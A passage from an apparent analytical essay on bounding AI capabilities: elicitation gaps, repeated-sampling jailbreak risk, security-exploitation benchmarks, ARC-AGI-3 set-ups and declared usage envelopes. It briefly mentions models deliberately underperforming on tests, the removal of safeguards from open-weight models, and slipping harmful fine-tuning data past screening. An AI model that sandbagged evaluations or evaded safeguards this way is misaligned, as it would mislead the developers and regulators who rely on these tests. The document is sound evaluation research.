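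The original forecasts also gave no range, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as a future improvement. A rough range is easy to calculate. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, ten scores have only nine gaps between them, so the best possible estimate of the slope has a standard error of about a third of the slope. In the worked example, the score rises by 0.4 ± 0.13 for every tenfold increase in prompts, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts runs from 7% to 21%. This range covers only one standard error in each direction and ignores both the uncertainty in the line's starting point and the possibility that the tail bends.

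Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six tenfold steps, compared with two for 100,000, so an error in the slope would have three times the effect on the score. Jones and colleagues nevertheless think that reaching billions of prompts would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

### Success over many attempts

Users can also send the same prompt many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five small, safety-trained open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had complied at least once with 74% of them. The figure for Phi-4 rose from 1.0% to 27%. The ranking of the models also changed as the number of samples grew, so someone who compares models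 on single answers can pick the wrong one as safer.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version, sample from that, and correct for the alteration:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and the fraction is the original model's probability of giving that answer divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as a hundredth. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The estimate will usually be too low if the original model has a way of being harmful that the unsafe version rarely shows. Each estimate also applies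 to only one wording of a request, and innocent rewording can change the probability by several powers of ten.

Researchers often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If task $i$ has a success probability of $p_i$ per attempt, its chance of success within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p_i)^k$. The average first-attempt score poorly predicts pass@k for larger $k$. If every task has a 1% chance per attempt, a model will solve about 63% of them within 100 attempts. If one task in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, the average first-attempt score is also 1%, but pass@k stays at 1% for any number of attempts.

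Predicting success over many attempts therefore depends on how many tasks have a small but nonzero probability of success. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticise the common method of plotting success against attempts on logarithmic scales and extending a straight line. The points all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and the true curve may become straight only after more attempts than the evaluator can run. Some of the resulting forecasts of the success rate exceeded 100%.

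Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit its two parameters to the number of successes and attempts on each task, and calculate the expected pass@k from the fitted curve. They also sample the hardest tasks more, because the easy ones contain little information about the tail. Their predictions for up to 1,000 attempts were more accurate than those of earlier methods on mathematics, programming and harmful-request datasets.

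They give 95% ranges from bootstrapping, which the straight-line forecasts lacked. As with the Chinchilla fits, these ranges account for sampling noise but not for the chance that the chosen curve is wrong. The method also assumes that a task's success probability stays fixed from one attempt to the next, so it does not cover a user who learns from each failure or an AI agent that reads an error message and fixes its code.

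### Bounds with a stated coverage

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the kind of bound a safety margin needs. It presents a way to predict how many responses a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. A lower bound on that number gives an upper bound on the risk. If the lower bound for a prompt is 200, the first unsafe response should not come before the 200th attempt.

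Many prompts produce no unsafe response before the evaluator runs out of budget. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while most patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues borrow their methods. A model first predicts how many safe responses each prompt will produce before the first unsafe one. The researchers then compare these predictions with results on separate prompts, and adjust the predictions until the estimated share of prompts that produce an unsafe response earlier than predicted is no more than 10%. The adjustment is a form of conformal prediction, so it works even if the original predictions are poor.

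In a test on about 99,000 sentence openings and some 30 million responses from a small Llama model, coverage stayed close to the 90% target. Unlike pass@k, the method allows attempts on the same prompt to depend on one another. It can therefore cover an attacker who adapts, provided that the evaluator calibrates it on attacks of the same kind.

As with other conformal methods, the guarantee requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the old ones. It also holds only on average, so it may fail for the prompts with the most reassuring bounds. In a deployment with a million different prompts, 90% coverage would allow 100,000 of them to produce an unsafe response earlier than predicted. The researchers also capped the bounds in this test below 2,400 attempts to keep the test manageable, which is far too few to rule out a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses.

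## Test scores that rose when evaluators tried harder

A sampling bound assumes that the kind of prompt, the tools and the software around the model stay the same. Evaluators can get a very different score from the same model by changing them. In some documented cases, this difference, called the elicitation gap, was larger than the improvement from one model version to the next.

### Meta's security tests

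In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting flaws in small programs. In the buffer overflow tests, the model had to supply an input that overran the program's memory and made it print a score it could not normally reach. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

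A few months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, raised the same model's average on these tests to 1.00. Meta's prompt had contained the program's whole source code and asked for a single string in a fixed format. The model could not write out any reasoning, run the program or correct a mistake. Glazunov and Brand thought this was unrealistically hard, because human researchers make a guess, test it and revise it.

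The evaluators' own set-up, called Naptime, let the model reason at length and take up to 16 steps. The model could browse the code, run Python scripts to calculate exact inputs and use a debugger to watch the program. Naptime also checked every solution automatically, so the model could make several independent attempts and needed only one to work. The table gives average scores on the buffer overflow tests.

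| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Extra attempts alone achieved little. With Meta's prompt, the models earned only half credit in these reruns, and only for inputs whose length happened to fall within a range of four bytes. The often-quoted 5% is therefore probably an average of partial credit rather than the share of flaws that GPT-4 Turbo exploited. Some of the other changes took very little effort. For example, adding one sentence that told Gemini 1.5 Flash to find a vulnerability and exploit it raised its 20-attempt score from 0.26 to 0.72.

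Meta's result was a sound upper bound for the conditions it tested, but within months it failed as a bound on what the model could do in later use. Meta's conclusion about real attacks may still have been right. Glazunov and Brand thought models needed substantial progress before they could help much in daily security work, where nobody guarantees that a flaw exists or shows the researcher where to look. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, agrees that the model was not dangerous but points out that Meta's tests had not shown this.

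### Gaps measured in 2025 and 2026

Two evaluators also got different scores for the same Anthropic model. On part of RE-Bench, a machine learning research benchmark on which an expert's solution scores 1, Anthropic measured 0.21 for the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Stein-Perlman, METR had already obtained 0.51 for the older model on the same tasks. That is 0.30 above Anthropic's score for that model, ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic measured between the two models.

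The cause is unclear. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a modified subset of four tasks and says the scores are not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in internal infrastructure. Stein-Perlman suspects weaker elicitation but says there may have been a good reason for it. The system card mentions at least one failure that a user might easily fix. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model tended to stop after extracting only part of the data.

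Changing the scoring rule can be enough to raise a score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, where the model had one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. The second figure is more relevant to a user who can easily check several outputs and keep the best. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because a developer could probably raise a 10% success rate much further without great effort.

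Evaluators sometimes acknowledge that they have not found the limit of a model's capability. In 2024, METR could not confidently give an upper bound for OpenAI's o1-preview, because a little work on the software around the model had improved its results substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 was about level with the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on tasks requiring autonomy, but METR could not tell how capable it would be after much more elicitation, such as fine-tuning it to work as an agent. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, cites earlier METR work in which elicitation mattered much more than the model version on some agent tasks.

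Large gaps in scores still appeared in 2026. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. One model's success rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness.

Riegler and colleagues found an even larger difference with a model of only 1.2 billion parameters and a program containing nine planted flaws. The model found all nine when it ran as part of a full pipeline. Without the pipeline's hand-made components, it could not use any of them to trigger a crash, although it pointed to the right line of code for two.

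Those components included pattern searches and a prepared collection of exploits, so most of the skill was in the software rather than the model. A harness that contained the answers would give any model a perfect score. An upper bound that allowed unlimited help would therefore be meaningless, so evaluators have to specify how much help it allows.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 30 points on one test is hard to compare with a gain of 0.3 on another. Researchers therefore convert improvements into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. If a benchmark score rises by $s$ points with every tenfold increase in training compute, an improvement of $\Delta$ points has a compute-equivalent gain of

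$$G = 10^{\Delta/s}$$

Suppose that using ten times the training compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score. Better tools that add 7 points then have the same effect as using about 5 times the training compute, and tools that add 13 points have the same effect as using about 20 times. On a benchmark where ten times the compute adds 20 points, the same 7-point gain is equivalent to using only 2.2 times the compute.

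Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023, in a survey of techniques such as better prompting, tool use and choosing among several answers. Most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures describe models and techniques from 2023 or earlier.

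More recently, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly 10 times as much training compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on three tests of science and mathematics. OpenAI achieved this gain through further training. An outside user could not have done that training without the model's weights, but someone who stole them might have been able to.

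Such large gains seem to be rare. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that many of the improvements leading companies discover are worth about 1.2 times the compute, some about 2 times, and a few about 10 times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements made after training amount to a factor of about 3 per year. At that rate, a tenfold margin in training compute would last about two years, though a single tenfold discovery would use it up at once.

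The gain also depends on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore defines the gain as a function $f(C)$, where a new method using compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method using $C$. If $f$ rises with $C$, an evaluator who measures the gain on a small model will underestimate it for a large one. The Naptime results fit this pattern: the tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo but greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score. Glazunov and Brand thought a model needed a certain level of ability before it could make full use of such tools.

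Some improvements have no equivalent in compute. For example, no amount of training compute would let a model without a browser report yesterday's news. The measure is also an average over a benchmark's tasks, so the overall gain can be modest even when the gain in a single dangerous skill is very large.

### Why the error is one-sided

Suppose $C$ now stands for the score a model would get with the best elicitation within the scope of the claim. The measured score is

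$$S = C - G_e + \varepsilon$$

where $G_e$ is the elicitation gap and $\varepsilon$ is random error that averages zero. The gap cannot be negative, because no effort can draw out more than the best effort would. On average, the measured score is therefore too low.

Testing on more tasks reduces only the random error. If a model completes 40% of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50%. With 10,000 tasks, it would run from 39% to 41%. If better tools would have raised the score to 65%, both intervals exclude it, and the second is more misleading because it looks more precise. The lower end is still useful, since the model can do at least that much under the tested conditions. The upper end is a limit on $C$ only if the evaluator also has an upper limit on the gap.

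An evaluator who knew the gap was exactly 25 points could add it to the score, but adding the median gap would give only a central estimate.

Other errors can make a score too high. Glazunov and Brand found an unintended, easy way to crash some of Meta's test programs, and after they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score on those tests fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Riegler and colleagues used a language model to grade 225 attempts to get harmful instructions from Claude Sonnet 4. It counted 40% as successes, but a person who checked those responses found nothing in them that an attacker could use. A developer can find such errors by inspecting the successes, but inspecting the failures is less conclusive because it doesn't show whether an untried method would have worked.

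### Whether evaluations can give upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart cite the Meta case to argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. They add that a model might fail tests of several component skills and then learn those skills from material it finds during the task.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that if the concern is a model acting on its own against its developer's wishes, evaluators must get close to the true limit of its abilities. They see no current way to justify a claim that evaluators have done this. They are less pessimistic about misuse, where evaluators only have to outdo human attackers.

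The opposing view is that a developer doesn't need a guarantee. Evaluators could instead predict a range for what, say, a motivated group could get out of the model with $1 million and two years of improving techniques. If the 95% upper limit of that range crossed the capability threshold, the developer would apply the stronger safeguards.

A failed test can be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, even though, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, a low score is not a maximum. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the evaluators would find the ability if it were present. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If a team that would find it 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.4%. If the team would find it only half the time, the chance falls to 11%. Evaluators can estimate their detection rate, as Kaur suggests,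 by testing models known to have the ability, but the estimate may be too high if abilities that researchers plant are easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

The probabilistic approach estimates the right quantity, since a safety margin needs only an upper limit with a stated probability, but the distribution of gaps is hard to find. Suppose a model scores 40%, the threshold is 70%, and similar evaluations have understated capability by 15 points on average. If the gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% limit is 63% and the developer can proceed. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the limit is 71% and the developer cannot proceed.

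The published cases are too few to show which is closer, and writers usually publish them because the gaps are striking. Stein-Perlman calls his own examples cherry-picked. Gaps are also likely to be correlated across models, as forecasting errors are across benchmarks, so a few years in which no result exceeded a developer's 95% limits would be weak evidence that the limits were right.

For misuse, a probabilistic later-use bound seems possible for a specified attacker, budget and period. The 95% would still be largely a judgment, because there is no long record to check its coverage against. The case for such a bound is much weaker for an autonomous model, where evaluators can't use the skill of human attackers as a standard. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list and justify their assumptions, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, and to halt development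 if the justification fails. A developer that relied on a probabilistic bound could meet this requirement by publishing its assumed distribution of gaps and the evidence for it.

### Ways to estimate the gap

The most direct method is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and see how far its score rises. Evaluators can do this only if they know the task and have examples to train on. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators could do this for known kinds of software flaw, but not for a kind that no human has discovered.

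Evaluators cannot easily predict how much training will improve a model without training it. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, examined 18 post-training runs on two models with 1.5 billion parameters, using up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems. Signals available before training, such as the model's initial success rate and a larger model's success rate, explained only 24% to 30% of the explainable variation in improvement. But separate runs from the same starting model largely improved on the same rarely solved problems. This suggests that evaluators' own training runs would reveal much of what another team's could. However, the study covered only small models and one subject, and every run might have missed the same ability.

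A second approach is to give evaluators advantages that users lack. In its biological tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used a version without safeguards where one was available, and let it produce several answers and keep the best. If evaluators with these advantages fail, attackers without them should usually fail too. This assumes that the attackers don't have enough extra skill, time or money to make up for the missing access.

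That assumption can be demanding. The team that ran the command-line comparison also spent seven days on an automated search for better harnesses, using 192 GPUs. With a model whose weights were public, the search found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, two of them critical. An evaluator who spent an afternoon adjusting prompts would have had no basis for ruling out such a result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy half marks on this point. The policy listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools, but did not show that the effort would match that of likely attackers.

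Evaluators can also plot the score against effort and see whether it levels off. Suppose a model scores 30% after one hour of elicitation, 40% after ten hours and 45% after a hundred. If the gain keeps halving with each tenfold increase in effort, the score will approach 50%. If the gain stays at five points, the score will reach 60% after three more tenfold increases. The three measurements fit both possibilities, so the evaluator has to assume a shape for the curve.

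A real plateau can also be misleading, because it applies only to the kind of effort plotted on the horizontal axis. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the memory corruption tests after Glazunov and Brand removed the easy solution.

| Set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Naptime | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

With Naptime, the model scored about 0.32 on its first attempt, which someone who had only the first row could reasonably have taken as its limit. Longer runs also raised scores. On the original version of these tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 after 20 attempts of up to 16 steps each, and 0.76 when each attempt could take up to 32. A levelling-off in scores is therefore much better evidence of a model's limit if it persists when evaluators vary the tools, prompts and run length.

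The last method is to correct the score based on past gaps. Adding percentage points could push a score above 100%, so evaluators can instead multiply the odds of success, which are the success rate divided by the failure rate. A rise from 20% to 80% takes the odds from 0.25 to 4, a factor of 16.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 23% of a set of hard software problems, and Anthropic's threshold on that test was 50%. The table shows what its score would be if more effort from evaluators raised it as much as in three documented cases. The calculation treats all the scores as success rates.

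| Past case | Change in score | Factor in the odds | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 12% to 55% | 9 | 73% |
| Command-line tasks | 20% to 80% | 16 | 83% |
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo, one attempt | 5% to 71% | 47 | 93% |

All three corrections put the model well above the threshold, which it would have reached with a factor of 3.4. The corrections are probably too large, because Anthropic had given the model tools and refined its prompts after studying its failures, so its remaining gap was presumably smaller than the one between Meta's bare prompt and Naptime. This kind of correction assumes that past evaluators tried about as hard as the present ones, and it can be far too pessimistic if they tried less hard.

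A margin based on past gaps can also be too small. The higher score in each past case is only the best that anyone had achieved by then, so the recorded gap is a lower bound. Gaps may also differ between models. An evaluator who measured Naptime's effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo and used it as the margin for GPT-4 Turbo would have added almost nothing to GPT-4 Turbo's score. In Duan's experiment, improvements on individual problems had a correlation of only 0.25 between the two starting models.

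Even if the past cases are comparable, a 95% upper limit requires at least 19 of them, by the same ranking argument used in conformal prediction. With only three, the next gap has a 1 in 4 chance of being larger than all of them.

All four methods assume that the model is not deliberately underperforming. Mahran argues that if it is, trying harder to elicit its abilities does not raise the level of ability that the test can rule out, but changing the evaluator can.

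## GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and bounds tied to stated conditions

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026 with the benchmark's standard set-up, and 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. Frontier models had scored under 1% when the benchmark launched in March of that year.

Both scores are valid. One organisation ran both tests and stands by both results, because the tests measure different things. By contrast, when Google's researchers got better results from GPT-4 Turbo than Meta had, they were correcting a weak test. Anyone setting an upper bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's ability first has to state the conditions under which people will use it.

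### The benchmark and its two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize, the non-profit that makes the benchmark, announced it on 25 March 2026.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games. A score of 100% is therefore well above ordinary human performance.

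The standard set-up gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model can keep notes it chooses to write, but not its private reasoning. The other set-up, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, preserves that reasoning in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue from the summary. By default, ARC Prize doesn't let models run code or search the web.

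The second set-up grew out of a complaint about the 7.8% that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored in July 2026. The score seemed odd for a model that had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI looked at the game logs and found two causes in the official software. The software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move from a list of past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the history once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

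OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result and used public games, which anyone can study in advance. But ARC Prize later made the comparison itself, on games it keeps private, and found a larger gap. The table gives ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six settings for how long the model reasons. The costs are for the whole run at retail prices.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
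|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The better set-up also cost less. On games that the model solved with both set-ups, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Within each set-up, the run with the most reasoning cost the least, and the run with no reasoning cost the most. A spending limit of $30,000 per run would have excluded most of the weaker results and allowed all the strongest, so it would not have usefully limited capability.

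ARC Prize's *Results* page gives a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each model, which can mislead anyone who reads a trend from it. The July score for GPT-5.6 is 7.78%, from the standard set-up. The September score for GPT-6 is 99.95%, which matches its score with the adapter. That is a rise of 92 points in eight weeks, but 37 of those points came from changing the test. With the standard set-up for both models, the rise is 55 points, which is still remarkable.

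The set-up can even change which model looks more capable. With the standard set-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%, according to Faisal. On ARC Prize's results page, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and Fable 5.2 scores 97.7%.

### Which system the score describes

OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard interface as the fair way to compare companies. Each position is right for its own purpose, but OpenAI's is the relevant one for a safety margin. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product Codex already retain reasoning and use compaction, so the standard score would bound a product that OpenAI doesn't sell.

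GPT-6 Astra's performance with the adapter isn't its limit either. ARC Prize also tried the model in PRO-LONG, an experimental set-up that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Outside puzzle games, too, what a model can do depends on its tools, the computation it can use and the person operating it. A claim that GPT-6.2 Astra cannot do X is therefore incomplete unless it specifies all three.

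### A declared envelope

A developer can specify these conditions in a declared envelope, which lists the tools, compute, access and user effort within which the developer claims a capability bound holds. Pilots similarly use "envelope" for the range of speeds and altitudes at which an aircraft can safely fly.

Let $C(b, n, T, f, h)$ be the success rate that a model reaches with a budget of $b$ tokens per attempt, $n$ attempts, a set of tools $T$, a level of fine-tuning access $f$ and a level of user skill $h$. The envelope $E$ contains every combination that the developer expects users to be able to reach. The bound $U(E)$ then has to satisfy

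$$C(b,n,T,f,h) \le U(E) \quad \text{for every } (b,n,T,f,h) \in E$$

with a stated probability, such as 95%.

The phrase "for every" matters because a developer has to test inside the envelope as well as at its edge. If a developer limited GPT-6 Astra users to low reasoning effort or less and tested the model only at low effort with the standard ARC-AGI-3 software, it would score 17.5%, but a user could switch reasoning off and get 35.2%. ARC Prize runs each test once, so chance may explain part of this difference.

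Enlarging the envelope of conditions can raise the bound but never lower it, because everything a user could do before is still possible. If the developer leaves a condition out, the claim either covers every value of that condition or has no clear meaning. User skill is the hardest condition to state. A developer might specify "a software engineer without security training who spends 40 hours on the task", and an evaluator could at least recruit people who fit that description.

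In an invented example, a developer tests a model on breaking into simulated company networks. The model has a command line and a browser, and users cannot fine-tune it. Each task allows one attempt, and the operator follows public instructions. The capability threshold is a success rate of 50%. The model succeeds on 30% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 42% with 10 million, so the developer assumes every tenfold increase in tokens adds 12 points. The developer then adds 5 points to the projected rate for uncertainty to get the upper limit.

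| Tokens per task | Expected success rate | 95% upper limit | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 35% | yes |
| 10 million | 42% | 47% | yes |
| 100 million | 54% | 59% | no |

The claim that the model stays below 50% holds at 10 million tokens but fails at 100 million. The upper limit reaches 50% at about 18 million tokens, less than twice the declared budget. The allowance should also widen beyond 10 million tokens, where the developer has no measurements, so the upper limit would reach 50% before 18 million.

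The other conditions, such as the number of attempts, matter just as much. If every task had the same 42% chance of success per attempt and attempts were independent, a user with five attempts would succeed at least once on 93% of tasks.

### Whether the curves level off

The figure of 12 points per tenfold increase is invented, but real scores often rise with inference compute, the computation spent when a model runs. AISI measured this in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), which tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated network attacks. Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator.

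AISI saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens, the largest budget it tested. The results therefore support a bound at the budgets AISI tried, but not at a billion tokens.

A model's score can improve differently with more attempts than with longer ones. In 2025 Epoch AI ran GPT-5 repeatedly on FrontierMath, and each doubling of the number of attempts added fewer newly solved problems than the last. This is good evidence that rerunning GPT-5 in the same way would not have solved the whole benchmark. It is weaker evidence about what GPT-5 could do in a longer attempt with better tools, and no evidence about later models.

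ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes curves that typically level off as models get more time to think. GPT-6 Astra's standard scores seem to do so, with successive steps up from low effort adding 21, 16, 4.5 and 3.4 points. The adapter took the same model to between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of effort, including none, although an evaluator who had only the standard scores could reasonably have expected a ceiling somewhere below 75%. The plateau applied to only one set-up, as GPT-4 Turbo's did with Meta's prompt. It came from the model's poor memory of the game, which more thinking at each move could not fully make up for.

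### What keeps use inside the envelope

An aircraft's controls can stop a pilot from leaving the flight envelope. How well an AI developer can keep a model's use within a bound's stated conditions depends mostly on who runs the model.

| Condition | Hosted model | Hosted model with fine-tuning | Released or stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and attempts | provider can limit them per account | provider can limit them per account | only the user's hardware limits them |
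| Memory and built-in tools | provider decides | provider decides | user decides |
| Further training | none | provider can screen data and test the result | unrestricted |
| Ending access | possible | possible | impossible |

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can count tokens and refuse requests. In the worked example, it could cap each account at 10 million tokens per task. But one person can open ten accounts and pass the work from one to the next in notes. The notes would lack the model's private reasoning, much as they do in the standard ARC-AGI-3 software, but GPT-6 Astra still scored 62.7% with that software. A rate limit therefore makes it harder to leave the envelope, but a cautious developer would set the envelope at several times the limit for one account.

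The provider also controls features such as retained reasoning, which raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score from 70.3% to 100%. It could withhold these features from users it doesn't know. That would lower the upper bound on what those users can do with the model, but it would also make the model slower and more expensive. Users can also write their own software to replace some of the missing features. The method that won first prize for papers in the 2026 ARC Prize stores everything the model saw and did, and lets the model search that record with code.

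Fine-tuning adds a much larger set of possible systems, since every training file produces a slightly different model. A provider can screen the files for dangerous material and test the tuned model before the customer gets it. The bound still has to cover the most capable model that could pass those checks, so evaluators need to try to get harmful training data past them.

Once a model's weights are released, nobody can enforce the conditions. The research organisation FAR.AI studied one consequence in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed. FAR.AI removed the safeguards from models in two open families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. It then tested what the models knew about biology,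 chemistry and hacking, and how often they refused harmful requests.

Removing the safeguards substantially increased the models' dangerous capability, and the increase was greater for larger models. One likely reason is that refusals hide more knowledge in a larger model. A developer who publishes a score measured with safeguards on as a bound will therefore make a bigger error with a large open model than with a small one. These are older models, and the measured gap, like other elicitation gaps, is only a lower limit on the true gap.

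Outsiders who have a model's weights also have unlimited time to build better software around it. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Faisal notes that all the winning solutions are open source and run offline. The competition used a different set of hidden games, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. Still, the best models had scored under 1% in March, and by December anyone could download a system that did far better.

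For a model with public weights, the upper bound should cover whatever the most capable plausible user could do with it, using any tools and training, for as long as copies exist. A physical limit on that user's hardware may still be worth stating. The same applies to a hosted model if its weights are stolen, so its bound depends on the developer's security. The developer should either list "nobody steals the weights" among the conditions or estimate the bound for an attacker who has them.

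### Envelopes defined in money

A budget stated in dollars would be easy for policymakers to understand and would reflect what attackers have to pay, but it would buy more computation every year. If the model in the worked example costs $10 per million tokens, the declared budget of 10 million tokens costs $100 per task. When the price falls to $1, the same $100 buys 100 million tokens, and the upper limit rises from 47% to 59% even though the model hasn't changed.

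The bound would fail well before that, because the upper limit reaches the threshold at 18 million tokens. This takes about ten months if the price halves every year, or three months if it falls tenfold every year.

Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. Those figures mostly reflect newer, cheaper models, so they overstate how quickly one particular model becomes cheaper to run. They are the right figures for bounding what an attacker with $100 can do with any model on the market. The trend seems to have continued. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's models mostly reach a given score at a much lower price than Anthropic's in OpenAI's launch charts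 for GPT-6.2, but OpenAI chose which charts to show.

Better software can have the same effect as a price cut. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra's run cost $40,705 with the standard set-up and $18,817 with the adapter, and the cheaper run scored 45 points higher.

A spending limit is also easy to set aside. ARC Prize's testing policy caps the cost of each run on its semi-private games, which it uses to rank frontier models, at $10,000. All twelve GPT-6 Astra runs in the table cost more than that, and the most expensive cost nearly five times as much. This did no harm, and ARC Prize published the costs, so readers can see that the runs exceeded the cap. But someone who relied on the policy alone would have thought the scores showed what the model could do for at most $10,000 per run.

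A developer can avoid the problem of falling prices by stating the budget in tokens or operations. But users tend to use more tokens as prices fall, so a token budget that covers nearly everybody this year may cover far fewer people next year. It makes sense to state the budget in money as well, with the date and price used for the conversion.

### Moving the problem into the conditions

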